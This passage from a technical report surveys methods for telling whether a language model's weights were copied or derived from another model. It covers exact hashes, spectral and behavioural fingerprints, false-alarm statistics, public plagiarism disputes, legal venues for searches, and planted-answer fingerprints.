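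These tests covered only image-recognition models, and Liu and colleagues left language models to future work. Their hash probably isn't made of ordinary bits, because they report distances of up to 375 and their formula can't give a distance above 1 for two strings of bits.

*LoRA-Hash* (He, Chen and colleagues) presents a simpler method for adapters. For each layer, the method multiplies the adapter's two thin matrices to get the full table of adjustments, BA, and rescales the numbers so that no layer dominates. It then joins the layers into one long list, cuts the list into equal segments and finds the largest number in each. A bit is 1 if a segment's largest number is greater than the next segment's, and 0 otherwise. If the largest numbers in four segments are 5.1, 3.2, 4.0 and 3.9, the bits are 1, 0 and 1. The smallest numbers give a second set of bits. To compare two adapters, the method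 counts the bits that differ.

He and colleagues chose the largest and smallest numbers because most of an adapter's adjustments are close to zero. Removing many of these near-zero adjustments hardly changed the output, but removing a few of the largest ones ruined it.

They tested LoRA-Hash on 6,000 adapters for the image generator Stable Diffusion: 500 real ones from the sharing site Civitai and 11 altered copies of each. With the threshold set to allow false matches in 0.1% of cases, it found 99.4% of the altered copies among unrelated adapters. SimHash, a general-purpose similarity hash, found 88.2%. This comparison is the closest thing to a test of such hashes on weights. In a harder test meant to probe its limits, LoRA-Hash found only about 51%.

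The 6,000 adapters are therefore less varied than their number suggests. The alterations to the copies included added noise, pruning and mathematically equivalent rewrites, but He and colleagues assumed that the copier would not train the adapter further. They also calculated the false-match rate by assuming that unrelated hashes differ in half their bits, as in the sign-bit illustration. They warned that the real rate is usually higher, because adapters for the same model share some structure.

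### A spectral fingerprint, step by step

Spectral fingerprints describe the overall structure of a matrix instead of its individual numbers. Multiplying by a matrix stretches space by different amounts in different perpendicular directions. The matrix's singular values are these amounts, listed from largest to smallest.

For example, the matrix with rows (3, 0) and (0, 1) stretches one direction threefold and leaves the other unchanged, so its singular values are 3 and 1. Swapping the rows does not affect these values. Small changes to a matrix change its singular values only slightly, so a fingerprint made from them can still match after the rows are reordered and the model is lightly fine-tuned.

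One of the simplest versions comes from a different research group, He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models*. It uses the gate matrix, which in many language models helps control which intermediate results a layer passes on. The procedure has five steps:

1. Calculate the singular values of each layer's gate matrix and keep the largest 128.
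2. Divide each one by their total, so that they add up to 1. Call the results p₁, p₂ and so on.
3. Calculate the entropy, H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, and then e^H. This gives one number per layer.
4. Divide the layers into eight groups by depth and average the numbers in each group.
5. Compare the resulting eight numbers with those of another model.

In the small example, dividing the singular values 3 and 1 by their sum gives 0.75 and 0.25. Their entropy is 0.562, and e^0.562 is about 1.755, which can be read as the effective number of directions in which the matrix stretches space. If the two singular values were equal, this number would be 2. If fine-tuning changed them from 3 and 1 to 3.02 and 1, it would fall only to 1.752.

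The score is the squared correlation between the two models' sets of eight numbers. If the sets are a₁ to a₈ and b₁ to b₈, with averages ā and b̄, the score is:

[Σ(aₖ − ā)(bₖ − b̄)]² / [Σ(aₖ − ā)² × Σ(bₖ − b̄)²]

The score ranges from 0 to 1, and a high score means that the numbers rise and fall together through the layers. Averaging by depth lets the examiner compare models with different numbers of layers. The fingerprint fits in 32 bytes, and a developer could share it without revealing the weights.

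In a first test with 29 pairs of models, the method made no errors. Every related pair scored at least 0.91, even after pruning or quantisation, and no unrelated pair scored above 0.23. In a larger test with 120 pairs, using 64 singular values and a threshold of 0.9, the method missed 3 of the 30 related pairs and classified 4 of the 90 unrelated pairs as related.

A false-match rate of 4.4% might be acceptable when an examiner compares one suspect model with one stolen model, but a search through 1,000 unrelated models would produce about 44 false matches. The results also depend on the settings. With a threshold strict enough to exclude all false matches, the method found 25 of the 30 related pairs using 64 singular values, but only 13 using 128. He and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested merged models or the risk of false matches in large collections.

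### Fingerprints from pairs of matrices

*SELF* (Zhang, Xu and Zheng, 2025) uses a larger fingerprint, which can hold more information. For each of the first eight layers, it takes the 256 largest singular values of QKᵀ and the 256 largest eigenvalues of QᵀK, where Q is the layer's query matrix and K is its key matrix. To compare two models, it rescales each list of values and adds up the absolute differences between the models' lists. A total below 24 counts as a match.

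Using products makes the fingerprint harder to defeat. Doubling every number in Q and halving every number in K, a trick that defeats tensor hashes, leaves the product unchanged. More generally, if the thief multiplies Q by any invertible matrix C and makes the opposite change to K, the two changes cancel:

(QC)(K(C⁻¹)ᵀ)ᵀ = QCC⁻¹Kᵀ = QKᵀ

The fingerprint has 4,096 numbers, or about 16 kilobytes at 4 bytes each. Calculating it takes only a small part of the model. In Llama 2 7B, the 16 matrices hold 4% of the weights and take up about 537 megabytes, so an examiner might be able to calculate the fingerprint from a single recovered shard.

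Zhang and colleagues tested SELF on LeafBench, a collection of 65 models from seven families, and reported an accuracy of 99.6%. They chose the threshold of 24 partly because it gave the best result on LeafBench, so accuracy on new models may be lower. Accuracy on LeafBench stayed above 99% for thresholds from 22 to 26.

*Ghost in the Transformer* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) presents GhostSpec, a method that takes singular values from the query-key product and from a second pair of attention matrices. It also searches for the best way to line up the layers of two models, which helps if someone has added or removed layers. On 55 pairs, it reached an F1 score of 0.987, where 1 would mean no missed relatives and no false matches. The researchers picked the threshold that worked best on those same pairs.

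In a separate comparison, GhostSpec gave Llama-2-13B and Qwen1.5-14B a similarity of 0.78 out of 1. The two models come from different companies and have no known connection, so this looks like a false match. Qwen2.5-14B and its programming version, which are related, scored only slightly higher, at 0.87.

### How the methods cope with altered models

Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*, compared several kinds of fingerprint on the same models. One method, PCS, treats all of a model's weights as a single long list and calculates the cosine similarity of two lists:

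Σ wᵢŵᵢ / √(Σ wᵢ² × Σ ŵᵢ²)

The result is 1 if the weights are identical and close to 0 if they are unrelated. Another method, ICS, compares matrix products that stay the same when someone reorders the rows.

The researchers' own method, TrFP, runs both models on 200 short texts. At each layer, it measures how much the model's internal numbers change, how that change differs from the previous layer's, and how far the numbers are from their starting values. It compares only the sizes of these changes, so the order of the numbers doesn't matter.

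The table combines their results with SELF's distances for the same models. A score of 0.5 or more counts as a match for PCS, ICS and TrFP, as does a distance below 24 for SELF.

| Altered model | PCS | ICS | TrFP | SELF distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna: Llama 2 fine-tuned on 370 million tokens | 0.999 | 0.994 | 1.000 | 0.86 |
| Chinese-Llama-2: 13 billion tokens | 0.928 | 0.463 | 1.000 | 1.21 |
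| Code Llama: 500 billion tokens | 0.533 | 0.018 | 0.999 | 12.66 |
| Sheared-Llama 1.3B: Llama 2 after pruning only | 0.023 | 0.450 | 0.884 | 23.25 |
| Sheared-Llama 2.7B: pruned, then trained further | 0.028 | 0.407 | 0.910 | 9.81 |
| OLMo 2 7B, quantised with GPTQ | Not applicable | 0.007 | 0.892 | Not tested |
| EvoLLM-JP: merged from three models | 0.999 | 0.93–0.95 | 0.80–0.81 | 2.11–2.19 |

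**Fine-tuning.** All four methods easily recognise Vicuna. Models are harder to recognise after very long training. ICS misses Code Llama completely, and PCS is barely above its threshold. By the formula for sign bits, Code Llama's cosine similarity of 0.533 corresponds to about 82 differences out of 256. A cut-off of 64 would therefore miss it too, although 82 is still far below the 128 expected for an unrelated model. A longer sample would allow a cut-off closer to half the bits.

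Scores for the same method and model can vary between papers. Tang and colleagues give WizardMath, another fine-tuned version of Llama 2, a PCS score of 0.9996, but it scores 0.0250 in Zhang and colleagues' table, which reuses figures from an earlier paper. A likely reason is that fine-tuning sometimes adds rows to the word table. If the software doesn't line up the remaining weights correctly, it compares the wrong pairs of numbers.

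PCS fails when pruning removes whole rows and layers, because the weights no longer line up. ICS also falls below its threshold. SELF only just recognises the pruned 1.3-billion-weight model, with a distance of 23.25, compared with 34.53 for the closest unrelated pair in the main tests, Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B. TrFP works better because it compares how the models behave from layer to layer.

**Quantisation.** PCS can't read GPTQ's compressed format directly. ICS found almost no similarity for the quantised OLMo 2 but worked on the other two models in the test. TrFP scored between 0.83 and 0.92 on all three. In SELF's published results, the 4-bit and 8-bit versions of Llama 2 were both at a distance of 0.0156 from the original, and two Qwen2.5 versions shared a distance of 0.0041. Rounding to 4 bits should distort the weights much more than rounding to 8 bits, so someone should repeat the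 test before relying on it. GhostSpec's published tests didn't cover quantisation.

**Merging.** EvoLLM-JP is an easy test because its three parents are all fine-tuned versions of Mistral 7B, so their weights were already similar. The scores show that EvoLLM-JP belongs to the Mistral family, but they are too close together to show how much each parent contributed. A small contribution is harder to detect. SELF and the other methods tested on dot-v2.7 all failed to detect that it includes a small share of TinyLlama's weights.

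Some methods recognise nearly every derivative but also match many unrelated models. REEF compares the internal numbers that two models produce for the same texts. Tang and colleagues' main test had 98 related and 672 unrelated pairs, and REEF matched all of them at the 0.5 threshold. Two similar methods wrongly matched 98% and 71% of the unrelated pairs. PCS and ICS made no false matches but missed 8% and 6% of the related pairs. TrFP made no errors.

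REEF's problem is partly statistical. With 200 texts and 8,192 internal numbers for each, its similarity measure gave 0.976 for two sets of random numbers. A corrected formula gave 0.001, but even with it, seven unrelated language models had similarities between 0.61 and 0.80. Tang and colleagues suggest that models trained on similar text learn to represent it in similar ways.

The result can also depend on the choice of texts. Zhang and colleagues found that REEF's score for Llama 2 and the unrelated Mistral 7B ranged from 0.20 to 0.68, depending on the texts. They also searched for inputs that would make two unrelated models score as similar on a version of ICS, and raised the similarity from 28% to 95%. An examiner using an input-dependent method should therefore choose the texts before seeing the suspect's model. Methods that use only the weights avoid this problem.

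TrFP is the most accurate method in these tests, but it requires running the suspect model, which takes a complete copy and suitable hardware. SELF works even when an examiner has only part of a model and can't run it. The developer of a stolen model could prepare both fingerprints in advance, since TrFP's takes up less than 0.3 megabytes.

### Cisco's Model Provenance Kit

Model Provenance Kit, a free tool from Cisco, is close to a working reference set for inexact matching. It includes a public database of fingerprints for about 150 base models from more than 20 publishers. The models range in size from 135 million to over 70 billion weights. The tool's "scan" mode lists the database entries closest to a model the user supplies, and its "compare" mode compares any two models in detail.

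A database of 150 entries can cover far more than 150 models, because a fine-tuned model should match the base model it came from. The kit runs on an ordinary processor without a graphics card.

It works in two stages. The first compares the models' settings and architecture without loading any weights. If these don't settle the question, the second stage calculates five signals from the weights:

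| Signal | What it compares |
|---|---|
| Embedding anchor similarity | How the rows of the word table relate to one another |
| Embedding norm distribution | The overall size of each row, which reflects how common the word is |
| Norm layer fingerprint | The normalisation tensors |
| Layer energy profile | How the overall size of the weights varies from layer to layer |
| Weight-value cosine | The individual weights in a sample of matching layers |

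The software combines the signals into a score from 0 to 1. If it can't calculate one of them, for instance because the models have different numbers of layers, it uses the rest. The software uses normalisation tensors, which fits Mukherjee and colleagues' finding that training barely changes them. It also compares the models' tokenisers but leaves the result out of the score, because unrelated models often use the same tokeniser.

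Cisco tested the kit on 111 pairs of models, 55 related and 56 unrelated, with a threshold of 0.70. The kit made four errors, which Cisco attributes to extreme changes, such as shrinking a 12-layer model to four layers or rebuilding the whole vocabulary. Since these changes all produce related models, the kit apparently missed four related pairs and made no false matches.

Some of these misses may not matter in a search for leaked weights. Cisco counts distilled models as relatives, but a distilled model may contain none of the original's weights.

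The absence of false matches among 56 unrelated pairs is limited evidence that the error rate is low. A method that wrongly links 5% of unrelated pairs would still have about a 6% chance of making no errors in this test, yet it would produce seven or eight false matches on average when scanning one unrelated model against 150 entries. Cisco also designed the benchmark itself and used experiments to decide how much each signal should count. An outside test with new models would give a better estimate of the error rate.

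The first stage is a particular concern for forensic use because unrelated models can have the same architecture, yet Cisco says that two models with identical architecture specifications "can be confidently classified as related". The kit correctly separated an OpenLLaMA model from Llama 2 in Cisco's test, but an examiner should always run the second stage and report the weight signals separately.

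A developer could calculate the same fingerprints for its secret models and keep them in a private database. As with hashes, an examiner would use the public set to recognise ordinary derivatives and the private one to look for stolen models. A match with the private database would justify asking the developer to compare the weights directly.

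## What a match proves and where a search could be run

A developer who finds a match may want to accuse someone of stealing its model. That accusation combines three claims that each need different evidence: that certain bytes were on a drive, that one model descends from another, and that a particular person took the weights without permission.

### Presence, descent and theft

If a file has the same SHA-256 hash as a stolen shard, the drive almost certainly held a copy of that shard. A defence lawyer would do better to question the reference set than the match, since the developer may have hashed the wrong file or listed a tensor that also occurs in an open model. The match doesn't show when the file arrived, who put it there or whether the drive's owner knew about it. Several people may use the same server, and folder-syncing software can copy files without anyone choosing them. If the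 examiner finds only a few matching blocks in deleted space, the drive may never have held a complete model.

An exact match can also support a claim that one model descends from another, because separate training would not reproduce a distinctive tensor. When no tensor matches, the examiner has to rely on a similarity score, which is more likely to be wrong.

Neither result shows which model came first. Two models may also be similar because both descend from a third. Bin Adil and Aamir designed their tool, modelDNA, to report a tie when it can't tell which of two closely related models is the parent, such as versions 0.1 and 0.3 of Mistral 7B. When it finds a single match, it reports that the weights are "statistically consistent with derivation from" the other model, which is the strongest claim a score can support.

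Dated records can settle which developer copied the other's weights. The original developer should have training logs and early checkpoints, and may have published a hash of its reference set before the dispute. Someone who copied only the finished weights would struggle to produce early checkpoints.

Proving theft requires evidence from outside the weights. Access logs may show which account read a checkpoint, and network records may show a transfer of the right size soon afterwards. Investigators must then connect the account to a person, since someone else may have used the password, and show that the person lacked permission, which depends on contracts and licences. In the Miqu case, a hash might have identified the customer whose copy leaked. But that customer had the file lawfully, and Mistral would have needed other evidence to identify the employee who leaked it.

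### False alarms in a large search

Cisco puts the number of models on Hugging Face at more than two million. Suppose a developer compares all of them with a stolen model, using a method that wrongly matches 0.1% of unrelated models. The search will produce about 2,000 false alarms (2,000,000 × 0.001), however many real copies there are. If the method also finds every real copy, the results will be:

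| Real copies on the site | Total matches | Share of matches that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,000 | 0% |
| 10 | 2,010 | 0.5% |
| 100 | 2,100 | 4.8% |
| 1,000 | 3,000 | 33% |

The same method is much more convincing when investigators already have a good suspect. Suppose access logs suggest an even chance that a model on a seized drive is a derivative, and the method detects 95% of derivatives. After a match, the probability is:

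(0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.001) ≈ 99.9%

A second method with the same error rate would cut the 2,000 false alarms to two, but only if the two methods' errors were unrelated. Methods that analyze the same matrices will probably share some errors.

Nobody appears to have shown that a similarity method has a false-match rate as low as 0.1%. Bin Adil and Aamir tested modelDNA on 107 unrelated pairs and got no false matches. A method that falsely matches 2.8% of unrelated pairs would still have about a 5% chance of getting that result, and it would produce about 56,000 false alarms among two million models. To rule out a rate above 0.1% with the same confidence, researchers would need about 3,000 unrelated pairs with no false matches. They would need more if the pairs had models in common, as modelDNA's did, since those pairs came from 15 models and eight possible parents.

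*Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) shows how to calculate the risk of error for a single pair of models. The software makes altered copies of one model that would be as likely as the real one if the two models came from separate training runs. It then checks whether the real model is more similar to the suspect than the copies are. If the real model is more similar than all of 999 copies, the p-value is 1 in 1,000, meaning that separately trained models would produce such a result at most that often. The researchers tested all 210 pairs of 21 public models and correctly identified every related pair.

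The calculation relies on assumptions about how people built and trained the models. Large searches would also still produce many false alarms. With a cut-off of 1 in 1,000, a search of two million models would produce about 2,000. To expect fewer than one false alarm, the developer would need a cut-off below 1 in 2 million.

Exact matching largely avoids this problem if the developer's list leaves out tensors that also occur in open models.

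### Llama3-V and MiniCPM

Three public disputes show how much a score depends on the comparison with unrelated models. All three involved openly released models, so nobody alleged the theft of secret weights, but a case about secret weights would raise the same questions of evidence.

In late May 2024, a team that included two Stanford students released Llama3-V, a model that can process images. On Hugging Face, a user called pzc163 accused the team of copying MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, a model by Tsinghua University and the company ModelBest. The user pointed out that the two models' code and settings closely matched.

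MiniCPM's developers replied in the same discussion with a test. They had trained their model to read ancient Chinese characters written on bamboo strips, using images they had not released. On 1,000 of these images, Llama3-V and MiniCPM gave the same answer 87% of the time. No other pair of models in the test agreed on any image.

The two models also made many of the same mistakes. Of the 1,000 images, Llama3-V got 236 wrong and MiniCPM got 194 wrong, including 182 that both got wrong. That leaves 752 that both got right. Since the models gave the same answer on about 870 images, roughly 118 of those answers must have been identical mistakes.

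Using unreleased images strengthens this evidence, because models trained on the same public data can behave alike. *TokenPrint* (Wu, Zhao and Chen, 2026) compared models' most likely next words after 250 prompts. Models with the same training data but no shared weights had an average similarity of 0.48. Fine-tuned models averaged only 0.39 against their parents, and models with no known relationship averaged 0.22. The first two averages come from only three pairs each, but they show that similar behaviour alone doesn't prove copying.

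MiniCPM's developers also found that Llama3-V's weights ran in MiniCPM's code once they renamed the tensors. When they added random noise to MiniCPM's weights, the altered model got nearly the same test results as Llama3-V.

According to pzc163, a member of the Llama3-V team first said that its tokeniser came from an older MiniCPM model, but the two tokeniser files were different. Peng, in *Stanford University team apologises over claims they copied Chinese project AI model*, quotes the students' later admission that "our architecture is very similar" to MiniCPM's. They apologised on 3 June, according to Times Higher Education's *Chinese media turns Stanford AI plagiarism into ‘propaganda’* (2024), and Llama3-V's page disappeared from Hugging Face. The quoted admission covers only the architecture, so the tests remain the main evidence that the team copied the weights.

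### Pangu and Qwen

In July 2025, a group called HonestAGI accused Huawei of building its Pangu Pro MoE model from Alibaba's smaller Qwen2.5-14B. *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025) sets out the group's evidence. They calculated the standard deviation (spread) of the weights in each layer's query matrix, which gave each model a curve from its first layer to its last. They then calculated the correlation between the two models' curves, and repeated this for the key, value and output matrices.

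The four correlations ranged from 0.867 to 0.973 and averaged 0.927. Among the 12 models compared, most other pairs scored between 0.3 and 0.7.

Huawei replied on 5 July that it had trained the model from scratch on its own Ascend hardware. The accusers had also found a line in Huawei's code that read "Copyright 2024 The Qwen team, Alibaba Group". *Huawei Denies Plagiarism in Pangu AI Model* (zhangxinyue, 2025) quotes Huawei's response that it followed open-source licences and marked copyright in its code. The line is evidence that Huawei used some of Qwen's code, but Huawei could have done that and still trained its own weights.

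The dispute ended without a clear answer. According to The Decoder's *Huawei pushes back on AI model plagiarism claims*, Alibaba had not commented by 7 July, and the analysis disappeared from GitHub, though a copy remained in a web archive. Bin Adil and Aamir note that no neutral party repeated the analysis.

The comparison with other models makes the correlation of 0.927 suspicious, but 12 models are too few to show how often unrelated pairs score that high. Pairs within the Qwen family reached about 0.9. Correlation can also be high simply because both curves rise towards the later layers. For example, the curves 1, 2, 3, 4 and 2, 3, 5, 6 have a correlation of 0.99, although they have little in common except that both rise.

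Later research adds to this doubt. *Who Built This Model?* (2026) found that a fingerprint abbreviated as PDF gave high scores even to independently trained models. This may be the method used by Yoon and colleagues, who call theirs "parameter distribution fingerprinting". They showed that their method recognised a Qwen model that Alibaba had openly built from a smaller one, which is evidence that it can detect real derivatives but doesn't show how often it produces false matches. Huawei and Alibaba have both published the weights, so anyone with enough hardware could still test the claim with other methods.

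### Solar Open and GLM

The South Korean company Upstage built Solar Open 100B for a government project that required participants to train their models from scratch. On 1 January 2026, Ko Seokhyeon, head of the rival company Sionic AI, claimed that Solar Open 100B came from the Chinese model GLM-4.5-Air. Ko had compared the two models' normalisation tensors. The Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled* reports a similarity of 96.8% in certain sections, while Sionic AI's later account gives a cosine similarity of 0.99.

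The next day, Upstage presented its training records at a public meeting streamed on YouTube. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Upstage Firmly Denies Chinese Model Plagiarism Allegations*, the company argued that the similar tensors made up only about 0.0004% of the model and that such tensors have a high cosine similarity in any pair of language models. Ko apologised on 3 January for making the accusation before checking it further.

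Upstage's second argument is the better one. A tiny part of a model can be enough to identify it if that part is distinctive, but normalisation tensors usually contain positive numbers of similar size. These two short lists show the effect:

- 0.9, 1.1, 0.9, 1.1
- 0.9, 0.9, 1.1, 1.1

The lists (0.9, 1.1, 0.9, 1.1) and (0.9, 0.9, 1.1, 1.1) have a cosine similarity of 0.99. Both have an average of 1, and subtracting it leaves (−0.1, 0.1, −0.1, 0.1) and (−0.1, −0.1, 0.1, 0.1), which have a similarity of 0. The high score therefore came entirely from the shared average.

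Sionic AI repeated its analysis this way in *Solar-GLM Derivation Analysis Revisited*. The score for Solar Open and GLM fell from 0.99 to about 0.01. A model descended from GLM scored about 1.0, and Phi, an independent model, scored about 0.02. Sionic AI concluded that normalisation tensors alone aren't enough to determine whether one model descends from another.

Before accusing anyone, an examiner should compare the match score with scores from known derivatives, to see what to expect from a real copy, and with scores from independently trained models of the same design, to see how high a score can be without copying.

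### Deliberate disguise

Someone can rearrange a model's weights so that the stored numbers change but the model behaves the same. This can defeat tensor hashes and any similarity method that compares weights position by position. Some fingerprints are designed to tolerate it, including SELF, by Zhang and colleagues, who compared four methods:

| Method | Tolerates fine-tuning | Tolerates pruning | Tolerates rearranged weights | Resists false claims |
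|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCS | Yes | No | No | No |
| ICS | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| REEF | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| SELF | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A false claim here means choosing inputs that make unrelated models look alike. Zhang and colleagues made the ratings themselves and ranked their own method first, but they also tried to defeat it. Rearranging the weights of a small model, OPT-1.3B, moved its fingerprint by 0.0049, far below the threshold of 24. When they retrained Llama 2 7B to escape detection, its distance from the original stayed below 17, even after the training had badly damaged the model.

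In another test, they tried to make Llama 2 look like a derivative of Qwen2.5. The altered model was still only a distance of about 6.1 from Llama 2 and about 52.7 from Qwen2.5. This suggests that framing an innocent developer would be difficult too. Other attackers may find better methods, though, and Bin Adil and Aamir point out that attacks have already defeated fingerprints that researchers considered robust.

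*Independence Tests for Language Models* also includes a second test for rearranged weights, which compares the models' internal numbers as they run.

If two sets of weights show almost no similarity when compared position by position, but a lot under a method that tolerates rearrangement, someone may have altered the weights to hide their origin. Ordinary conversion programs also reorder weights and can produce the same pattern, so the examiner should reverse that reordering first.

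### Where a search could be run

Four places are worth comparing. The legal points below are general and apply to the US, and other countries have different rules.

| Place | Who can search | Readable files | Usual basis for a search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seized drive | Police examiners or a court's expert | All unencrypted files and remnants of deleted ones | A warrant, a court order or the owner's consent |
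| Model-hosting site | Anyone for public models, the site for private ones | Complete weight files | Public access, or the site's terms |
| Cloud provider | The customer and, within limits, the provider | Files that the customer hasn't encrypted with its own key | The customer's contract, or a warrant for the police |
| Company's own network | The company's security staff | Files on its computers, servers and backups | Company policy, within employment and privacy law |

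**A seized drive** allows the most thorough search, because the examiner can use every method from block hashes to similarity scores. The examiner needs legal authority even if the software only compares hashes. In *United States v. Crist* (2008), a federal court in Pennsylvania ruled that hashing the files on a computer was a search under the US Constitution. In a civil case, a developer can ask the court to appoint a neutral expert, so that it doesn't have to give its secret model to the other side. Zhang and colleagues assume a similar arrangement, in which a trusted examiner has temporary access to both sets of weights.

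**A model-hosting site** is the easiest place to start. Hugging Face shows a SHA-256 hash for each large public file, so anyone with a list of hashes can look for unaltered copies without downloading any weights. A similarity search has to download some of the weights. The modelDNA tool reads 100 to 300 megabytes of a 15-gigabyte model, which takes about two minutes. At that speed, searching the 2.9 million repositories that Hugging Face had in July 2026 would take 11 years over one connection, or 40 days over 100. The search could be shorter because many repositories don't hold large language models.

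Partial reading also works on quantised models. modelDNA read 149 megabytes of a 4-bit version of Mistral 7B and calculated a cosine similarity of 0.998 with the original, compared with 0.003 for an unrelated model of the same shape. Searching by label would be much less reliable, because more than 60% of the models on the site have no parent listed.

Only Hugging Face and the people with access can read private repositories on its site. Hugging Face already hashes uploads in chunks, so it could compare those hashes with a developer's list with little extra work. No US law appears to require this comparison, so whether it happens would depend on the site's policy and its terms with users.

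**A cloud provider** could find copies that never appear on a public site, but its customers expect it not to inspect their files. Some customers hold their own encryption keys, so the provider can't read the weights they store. US police generally need a warrant to make a provider hand over the contents of a customer's files.

The law is less settled when a company searches voluntarily and reports a match. In *United States v. Reddick* (2018), a federal appeals court allowed an officer to open files without a warrant because a company had already matched their hashes to known child abuse images. Another appeals court required a warrant in a similar case, *United States v. Wilson* (2021). Police who receive a report about weights would be safer getting a warrant before they open the files.

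The best place for a developer to look first is its own network. The developer already has the original weights and a list of the places allowed to hold copies, and it can investigate a false alarm without accusing an outsider. It can also link a matching file to the account that copied it, which helps show who took the weights. A regular search might find a copy on an employee's work laptop before the copy leaves the company. But the developer usually can't search employees' personal devices, and it should tell staff that it monitors work computers.

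### When only a served model is available

A thief may keep the weights on a private server and let users send questions to the model over the internet. An investigator without access to that server can't hash its files, but can still test how the model answers.

Chain & Hash lets a developer prepare for this by training secret answers into the model. Russinovich, Cai and Salem (2026), in *Hey, That's My Model! Introducing Chain & Hash, An LLM Fingerprinting Technique*, describe the procedure:

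1. Write ten unusual questions, which can be readable sentences or random strings of tokens.
2. List 256 possible answers, such as "Sure" and "Without a doubt".
3. Hash each question together with the full lists of questions and answers. The last byte of the hash is a number from 0 to 255, which selects the answer.
4. Fine-tune the model to give the selected answers, while keeping its answers to other questions the same.
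5. Put the ten questions to the suspect model. Two or more correct answers count as a match.

Without the hash, someone could ask any model ten questions, write down its answers and claim to have planted them. The hash selects the answers based on all ten questions, so changing one question changes the answers selected for all of them.

Russinovich and colleagues assume that an unrelated model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of giving each selected answer. The chance of at least two correct answers is then:

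1 − 0.999^10 − 10 × 0.001 × 0.999^9 ≈ 0.0000448

A search of two million models would produce about 90 false alarms. A copy that answers correctly 90% of the time would pass more than 99.99% of the time.

The rule of two is weak against a dishonest claimant who can try many sets of questions in private, because about 1 set in 22,000 would pass by chance. Russinovich and colleagues settle competing claims by testing the earliest public version of the model, but a secret model may not have one. The developer could instead publish a hash of its questions before any dispute. A court could also require five correct answers, which would reduce the chance of an accidental match to about 1 in 4 trillion.

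In tests on four models with up to 13 billion weights, the planted answers had a probability of 94% to 100% after training. Storing the weights as 8-bit integers reduced this by less than 2.5%. Fine-tuning had a larger effect, and the researchers sometimes had to repeat the questions to be 99% sure of getting two correct answers. They needed 35 rounds or fewer in all but one setting, which took 270.

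Repeating the questions also gives an unrelated model more chances to pass. If its answers vary independently from round to round, the chance of a false match rises from 0.004% to about 4.4% over 35 rounds. An examiner should fix the number of rounds in advance and require more correct answers the more rounds there are.

A thief can also use another model to reword every answer. In one test, this left only two of the ten planted answers detectable, just enough for a match. Rewording costs extra for every question and can make the answers worse.

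The developer has to plant the answers before the theft. If it didn't, it can still compare the suspect's ordinary answers with its own model's. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) tested this on 165 served models by comparing how often each gave particular one-token answers. With the cut-off set to make the two error rates equal, the method wrongly matched 7.3% of different models and missed 7.3% of true matches.

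One seller marketed a model as its own, but the model was as close to an open Qwen model as two samples from the same model usually are to each other. Another model, a Llama derivative that had been trained much further, looked more like Qwen than like any Llama model. Such tests can therefore miss a real derivative, and a match could come from similar training data. They are most useful as grounds for asking a court for access to the server, where an examiner could hash the files and compare the weights directly.
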